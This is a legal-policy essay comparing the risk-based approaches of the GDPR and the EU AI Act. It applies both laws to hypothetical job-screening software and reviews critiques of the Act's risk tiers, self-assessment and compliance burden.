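In 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Pietro Dunn and Giovanni De Gregorio compared it with the GDPR in *The Ambiguous Risk-Based Approach of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. They describe the GDPR as "bottom-up", because controllers evaluate the risk and choose the measures, and the AI Act as "top-down", because legislators define the categories. They place the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in between. Legislators sorted online services into four groups, but the largest platforms must assess their own risks and decide how to reduce them.

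| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates the risk? | The controller | The legislators; the provider only if it claims the exemption in Article 6(3) |
| The risk of what? | A particular processing operation | A type of practice, product or use |
| When? | Before processing starts, and again if the risk changes | When legislators or the Commission write or revise the lists; for the exemption, before the system goes on the market |
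| With what result? | Measures that vary with the risk, and extra duties above a threshold | A ban, the high-risk duties, transparency duties, or almost no duties |

Dunn and De Gregorio argue that the GDPR and the AI Act nevertheless share the aim of proportionality, which means preventing harm without burdening companies more than the risk justifies. The AI Act relies less than the GDPR on companies' own diligence to achieve this.

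The contrast with the GDPR is a little less sharp in the AI Act as adopted. The exemption in Article 6(3), which was not in the 2021 proposal, lets a provider make the first judgement about whether its own system is exempt. The provider of a high-risk system must also estimate its risks and reduce them until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", much as a controller does when preparing a DPIA. "Top-down" therefore describes how the Act assigns tiers better than it describes everything a provider does afterwards. The GDPR also has some top-down elements, such as the three cases in which Article 35(3) always requires a DPIA.

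### The job-screening software under the AI Act

The retail chain's screening software falls under Annex III, which lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The exemption doesn't apply, because scoring applicants on how well they would do the job is profiling. The software therefore stays high-risk even if a recruiter rereads every rejection, and the two managers' different scores for the same risk, 2 and 12, don't affect its tier.

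Other software in the same office could fall into different tiers. A tool that inferred applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews would be illegal, since the Commission's guidelines extend the workplace ban to recruitment. A chatbot that only answered questions about opening hours would be subject to transparency duties. A program that only converted applications into a uniform format might qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

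If the chain buys the screening software, the vendor, as provider, must do most of the work. It must manage risks, check its training data for bias, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. It must also test the software against measures and thresholds it set in advance. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so the vendor has to decide whether wrongly rejecting 2% of applicants is acceptable. The managers' disagreement could easily recur in that decision. The vendor can carry out the conformity assessment itself. If the chain developed the software for its own use, it would have the provider's duties as well as its own.

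As the deployer, the chain must follow the vendor's instructions, give competent staff the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them. It must also use the vendor's information in its DPIA, and that information may give the managers better figures.

The chain does not need a FRIA. Article 27 applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services when they use most of the systems in Annex III, and to deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that hired clerks with the same software would need one before first use. It would have to describe:

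- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the council will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The council's DPIA should already cover much of this, including the description of the process and the risks to applicants. The original Article 27(4) said the FRIA should "complement" the DPIA. The amended version allows the council to refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. However, a DPIA must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which Article 27 does not expressly require of a FRIA. The council must also send the results of the FRIA to the market surveillance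 authority, but there is no such general duty for a DPIA.

None of these high-risk duties applies before 2 December 2027. If the vendor has already put this type and model of software on the market by then, the duties will apply only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, such as the council's, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Both the chain and the council are already required to carry out a DPIA.

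## Do the objections to the transfer hold?

The AI Act's critics disagree with one another. Digital rights groups object to sorting AI by risk when people's rights are at stake. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, favours risk-based regulation but argues that the Act is a poor example of it. Other critics distrust the companies that carry out the assessments, or want someone to ask first whether society needs an AI system at all. Some of the faults they describe also exist in the GDPR, while others come from product-safety law or from the AI Act's omission of parts of the GDPR.

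### Rights and trade-offs

Access Now argued against a risk-based AI law in early 2021. It accepted that companies can sensibly assess risks to their own operations, but objected that they would now weigh those risks against other people's fundamental rights, which in its view nobody may balance against a company's interests. It also considered the GDPR a poor precedent, because that law mainly gives people rights and requires organisations to protect them, and refers to risk in only a few provisions.

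Access Now also argued that systems that look trivial can cause harm. Software that guesses people's gender from their faces is widespread, and few people think of it as dangerous, but it regularly misclassifies trans and gender non-conforming people. Access Now therefore wanted a human rights impact assessment for every AI application, public or private, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to develop or use it. It wanted a ban on any use that no safeguard could make acceptable.

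In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, published in the *UCLA Law Review*, Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta argue that the legislators weakened the AI Act's ability to protect human rights by moving away from the GDPR's rights-based approach. Leufer works for Access Now, and Hidvegi used to. Ebers agrees with them, although CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, supported his research. According to Ebers, violations of rights cannot be graded from trivial to serious, because an activity is either legal or illegal. Risk analysis also tends to work with averages, so a system can look acceptable for society as a whole while a few people suffer immense harm. A wrongful rejection rate of 2% gives little information about what happens to the 120 people whom the retail chain turns away.

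This account makes the GDPR look less dependent on risk than it is. In *The 'Risk Revolution' in EU Data Protection Law*, Quelle argued that if legislators require controllers to adjust their measures to risk, they cannot also maintain that the controllers' legal obligations are unaffected. The claim that nobody may weigh rights against other interests is also too strong. Under Article 52 of the EU Charter, legislators may limit most rights if the limit has a basis in law, is necessary, and serves the general interest or protects other people's rights. Courts usually have to do some weighing before they can rule that something is legal or illegal.

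Tobias Mahler, in a chapter of Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (2025), distinguishes risk regulation, which tries to reduce risks, from risk-based regulation, which scales duties to the risks. The AI Act's tiers are the second kind. They determine how much work a provider must do and leave people's existing rights unchanged. The Working Party accepted that kind of scaling in 2014, but it was writing about a law that gave people many rights. Ebers finds only two individual rights in the AI Act: to complain to a market surveillance authority (Article 85) and to receive an explanation of certain decisions (Article 86).

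The Act does contain bans, which Access Now and 61 other organisations had demanded. Patricia García Majado, in another chapter of the same volume, finds them less strict than they look. The rules on live biometric identification by police have so many exceptions that they read more like a detailed permit than a prohibition. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security or defence, and companies may export banned systems to countries outside the EU. Some bans also add little to existing law. Article 9 of the GDPR, for instance, arguably already covered software that infers people's race or political opinions from biometric data.

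That overlap is also the best reply to Access Now, because the GDPR's rights continue to apply. FPF, a privacy think tank, points out in *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* that the Commission based its proposal partly on the treaty article on data protection, so the new rules would to some extent complement the GDPR's. Applicants to the retail chain can still demand a copy of their data and ask for a person to review an automated rejection.

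The reply fails where there is no personal data. Suppose that a city uses AI to decide which bus routes to cut. The software works with passenger counts for each stop and census totals for each district, so the GDPR gives residents no rights against it. Annex III lists AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic, but not software that plans bus routes, so the high-risk duties and the right to an explanation don't apply either. If the software kept cutting routes in districts where many immigrants live, residents would have to rely on discrimination law and on national rules for challenging a council's decisions. Access Now's proposal would have required an assessment before the city used the software. Even some people affected by high-risk systems have few rights. Those who depend on a gas network that AI helps to run can complain to an authority, but they have no right to an explanation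 under Article 86, because it excludes critical infrastructure.

The EU legislators could have given people more remedies. Mahler notes that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024 that combines risk management with remedies for individuals.

### Tiers without measurements

Ebers expects legislators who write a risk-based law to weigh a technology's benefits as well as its harms, base their categories on evidence, and be able to correct a category that turns out to be wrong.

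On benefits, Ebers gives the example of an opaque neural network that may diagnose a disease more accurately than a program whose reasoning doctors can follow. The medical devices regulation lets a manufacturer accept a risk if the benefits outweigh it. The AI Act applies to many of the same devices but focuses mainly on preventing risks, so it is unclear whether a manufacturer may accept some opacity in exchange for better diagnoses. Ebers goes too far in saying that the Act does not consider benefits, since Article 7 requires the Commission to take them into account when it adds uses to Annex III, but that requirement doesn't help the manufacturer.

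The lists rest on little evidence. The Commission itself wrote in 2021 that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce. Ebers writes that it relied heavily on a public consultation, which included closed questions with suggested answers, instead of studying particular uses, and that its proposal departed in places from what most respondents wanted. Parliament and the Council later added bans and high-risk uses with little or no justification. Ebers also reports that France and Germany lobbied over the computing threshold for general-purpose models to keep two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

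As a result, some boundaries of the lists look odd. A tool that only finds duplicate records can fall under Annex III because of the sector that uses it, and its provider then has to claim the exemption. A robot that chats with elderly people in a care home may affect their mental health, yet it can fall outside the high-risk duties if it does not count as a medical device.

Mahler reaches a similar conclusion but does not disapprove. The word "risk" occurs 776 times in the Act and its annexes, but the Commission published no risk tables or estimates of probability and severity to support the list of high-risk uses. Mahler considers the tiers a legitimate product of political negotiation and the pyramid a useful way to explain them. One could describe traffic law in the same way, with tanks as an unacceptable risk, cars as high-risk, electric scooters as limited-risk and bicycles as minimal-risk,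 but nobody would suppose that the legislators had calculated these levels.

The label "high-risk" can cause confusion, though. The retail chain's screening software keeps that label even after its vendor has reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and an authority may still decide under Article 79 that the software "presents a risk". Mahler suggests that a neutral name such as "Category A systems" might have been clearer.

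The GDPR comes closer to what Ebers wants, because a controller assesses its own processing instead of consulting a list. Gellert (2021), in *The role of the risk-based approach in the General data protection Regulation*, compared the GDPR's approach with the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. As Mahler reports, Gellert noted that the GDPR's approach rests on the controller's accountability and that the AI Act departs from this.

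However, if the law assigned tiers by rating each system separately, a provider could choose whichever score suited it. The retail chain's two managers, for example, scored the same risk at 2 and at 12. A fixed list prevents providers from choosing in this way and lets them find out in advance which rules apply. Similarly, a driver cannot escape a speed limit by arguing that the road was empty. The exemption in Article 6(3) already allows some individual judgement, but only in the provider's favour.

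Lists do go out of date. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, gives the example of large language models, which forced legislators to change the draft late. The Commission can update Annex III only within the annex's eight areas. Ebers thinks that guidelines, standards and the Commission's powers to amend the Act could fix most of the faults. The lack of evidence may be the hardest to fix. A company has no say in whether its type of system is on the list, so it has a fair claim to see the reasons, but the legislators gave hardly any for many entries.

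### Companies that assess themselves

A company that assesses its own system has a motive to find the risk acceptable. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, show that EU digital law guards against this less than older risk regulation does. Drug companies also run their own trials, but a public agency examines the data and has the decisive say before a drug goes on sale. Under the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, companies largely shape the assessments themselves, and authorities typically step in only after harm or a breach of the rules. Vargas and De Gregorio attribute this to companies knowing more than regulators. Companies hold the data and understand how their systems work, so regulators depend on what the companies disclose.

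The harms are also harder to measure. Inspectors can measure air pollution in micrograms per cubic metre and radiation in millisieverts, and compare the result with a legal limit. Vargas and De Gregorio find no comparable unit for algorithmic bias or the misuse of data, so assessments rest on legal and ethical judgement. This is only partly true of the retail chain, which can count wrongful rejections and, if it has the necessary data, compare them between ethnic groups. But the chain must still use judgement to decide whether 120 wrongful rejections a year is too many.

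The contrast with medicines is weaker for surgical robots, which need an outside assessment, than for hiring software. Even providers of hiring software normally can't choose their tier, so they have less freedom than a controller under the GDPR.

*Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (2024), an article in the *Virginia Journal of Law & Technology*, predicts significant enforcement problems. It draws on experience with the parts of the GDPR that depend most on technology and self-regulation, and argues that the proposed AI Act relied on self-regulation to a similar extent.

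The available evidence on the quality of DPIAs supports this worry but does not show how widespread the problem is. It consists mainly of the errors that Kloza and colleagues describe and a few fines. Authorities tend to investigate where they suspect a problem, so fines do not show what share of all DPIAs is poor. Controllers need not publish their DPIAs, which makes it hard for researchers to collect a representative sample. There are no compulsory FRIAs to examine yet, because the duty to conduct them starts in December 2027.

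Mantelero, writing about the draft Act, gives a reason to expect early FRIAs to be worse than early DPIAs. When the GDPR introduced the DPIA, organisations could draw on four decades of data protection law and on established methods for assessing effects on privacy. The FRIA's closest precedent is the human rights impact assessment, which businesses have adopted only recently and which usually covers a project's effects on the people living around it, whereas the people affected by an AI system may live anywhere. Mantelero doubts that technical standards bodies can supply a better method, since they have little expertise in fundamental rights.

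Mantelero also draws a sharper contrast between the laws than their texts support. If the risk of processing stays high, the GDPR only requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority, whereas Mantelero says it keeps the processing off the market. Mantelero sees the AI Act as different because it allows a system whose risk is merely "acceptable", but a DPIA also involves deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

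Of all the objections, this one applies most clearly to both laws. The AI Act could have taken the weakness from product-safety law rather than the GDPR, since product-safety law also lets many manufacturers assess their own products. The objection is not a reason to stop asking companies to assess risk, because regulators would then know even less. Outside checks on a sample of assessments would address the conflict of interest more directly. Access Now went further and wanted independent experts and regulators to carry out the assessments, before a system is in use and regularly afterwards.

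### Whether anyone wants the system

Risk management begins after someone has decided to build a system, and is meant to make that system safer. Mantelero's main objection is that developers should first find out whether the people who will live with the system consider it acceptable, and that projects are likely to fail otherwise. Mantelero cites, among other cases, Sidewalk Toronto, a Google sister company's plan for a city district full of sensors. The company abandoned the plan in 2020 after long public opposition over data, but it blamed economic uncertainty, so the case is suggestive at best.

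A city council might use screening software to hire clerks. Even if the vendor eliminated every wrongful rejection, residents might not want software to choose the people who will handle their affairs. Neither the conformity assessment nor the FRIA covers that objection. The DPIA comes a little closer, because the council must consider whether the processing is necessary and, where appropriate, ask for the views of those whose data it uses. But the council judges necessity against its own purpose of filling the posts, and the people it might consult are applicants rather than residents.

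In Mantelero's view, the AI Act also lacks an equivalent of the GDPR's principles, which guide how an organisation designs its processing before anyone assesses a risk. Parliament proposed general principles for AI in 2023, but such principles appear only in a recital of the adopted Act.

Mantelero sees this as the usual compromise in the first law on a new technology. In the early Industrial Revolution, steam engines often exploded, and legal systems tolerated much of the harm until safety measures became cheaper. The EU had another reason to be lenient, because it has few large AI companies of its own and did not want to hold them back. For the meantime, Mantelero proposes a review by independent experts that involves the affected community and has the developers' support.

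Mantelero acknowledges that this remedy has its own problem, since social values, unlike human rights, provide no common standard for judging a system. A community in one country may welcome a system that a community in another rejects, so it is hard to see how a single EU law could settle the matter for both. Legislators did settle it for the practices they banned, and an elected council can refuse to buy the software. People have less say over the systems private companies use. The retail chain's applicants have no vote on how it hires, and the AI Act does not require the chain to consult them.

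### The complaint that the Act demands too much

Vera Lúcia Raposo argues almost the opposite in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), published on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog. Raposo considers the duties for high-risk systems excessive and believes the 2026 amendments mostly postponed the problems. The standards bodies have not finished the harmonised standards that providers are supposed to follow, and more time will not help a provider if the standard is still missing at the new deadline. The standards are also meant to apply across sectors as different as healthcare and policing, so one that works for a hospital may be nearly useless to the police. Products that fall under several laws need notified bodies competent in all of them, and few such bodies exist.

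The amendments also narrowed the high-risk class for products and let deployers reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment in a fundamental rights impact assessment, so it is a little unfair to say that they only bought time. Raposo welcomes the new ban on AI-generated intimate images and sees some value in the planned EU-level sandbox, a scheme in which companies can test AI under an authority's supervision. An article on Jean Monnet Saar, an academic website on European law, objects to the method, in which the Commission collected specific complaints about the Act in workshops and turned them into technical changes that even specialists find hard to follow.

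The political argument over the burden extends beyond the AI Act. *Handling Data Power While Improving Competitiveness* (2025), from the Martens Centre, the think tank of the centre-right European People's Party, complains that the GDPR and the AI Act make entrepreneurs spend time and money on legal work. It proposes strict duties for organisations with great power over data and lighter ones for everyone else. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that industry found the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

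No provider has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties, so nobody can say from experience whether they cost more than they are worth. Raposo's examples are better evidence that the rules are unclear than that they are excessive. A company that does not know which standard to follow may spend a lot on lawyers even if the eventual duty is modest, and large companies can afford this more easily than start-ups. Raposo adds that unclear rules also fail to protect people's rights, since authorities will apply them inconsistently.

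Most of these difficulties come from the Act's product-safety side and have little to do with the GDPR. Standards bodies that usually deal with physical hazards, such as a machine's moving parts, must now also write requirements for software that can discriminate against job applicants.
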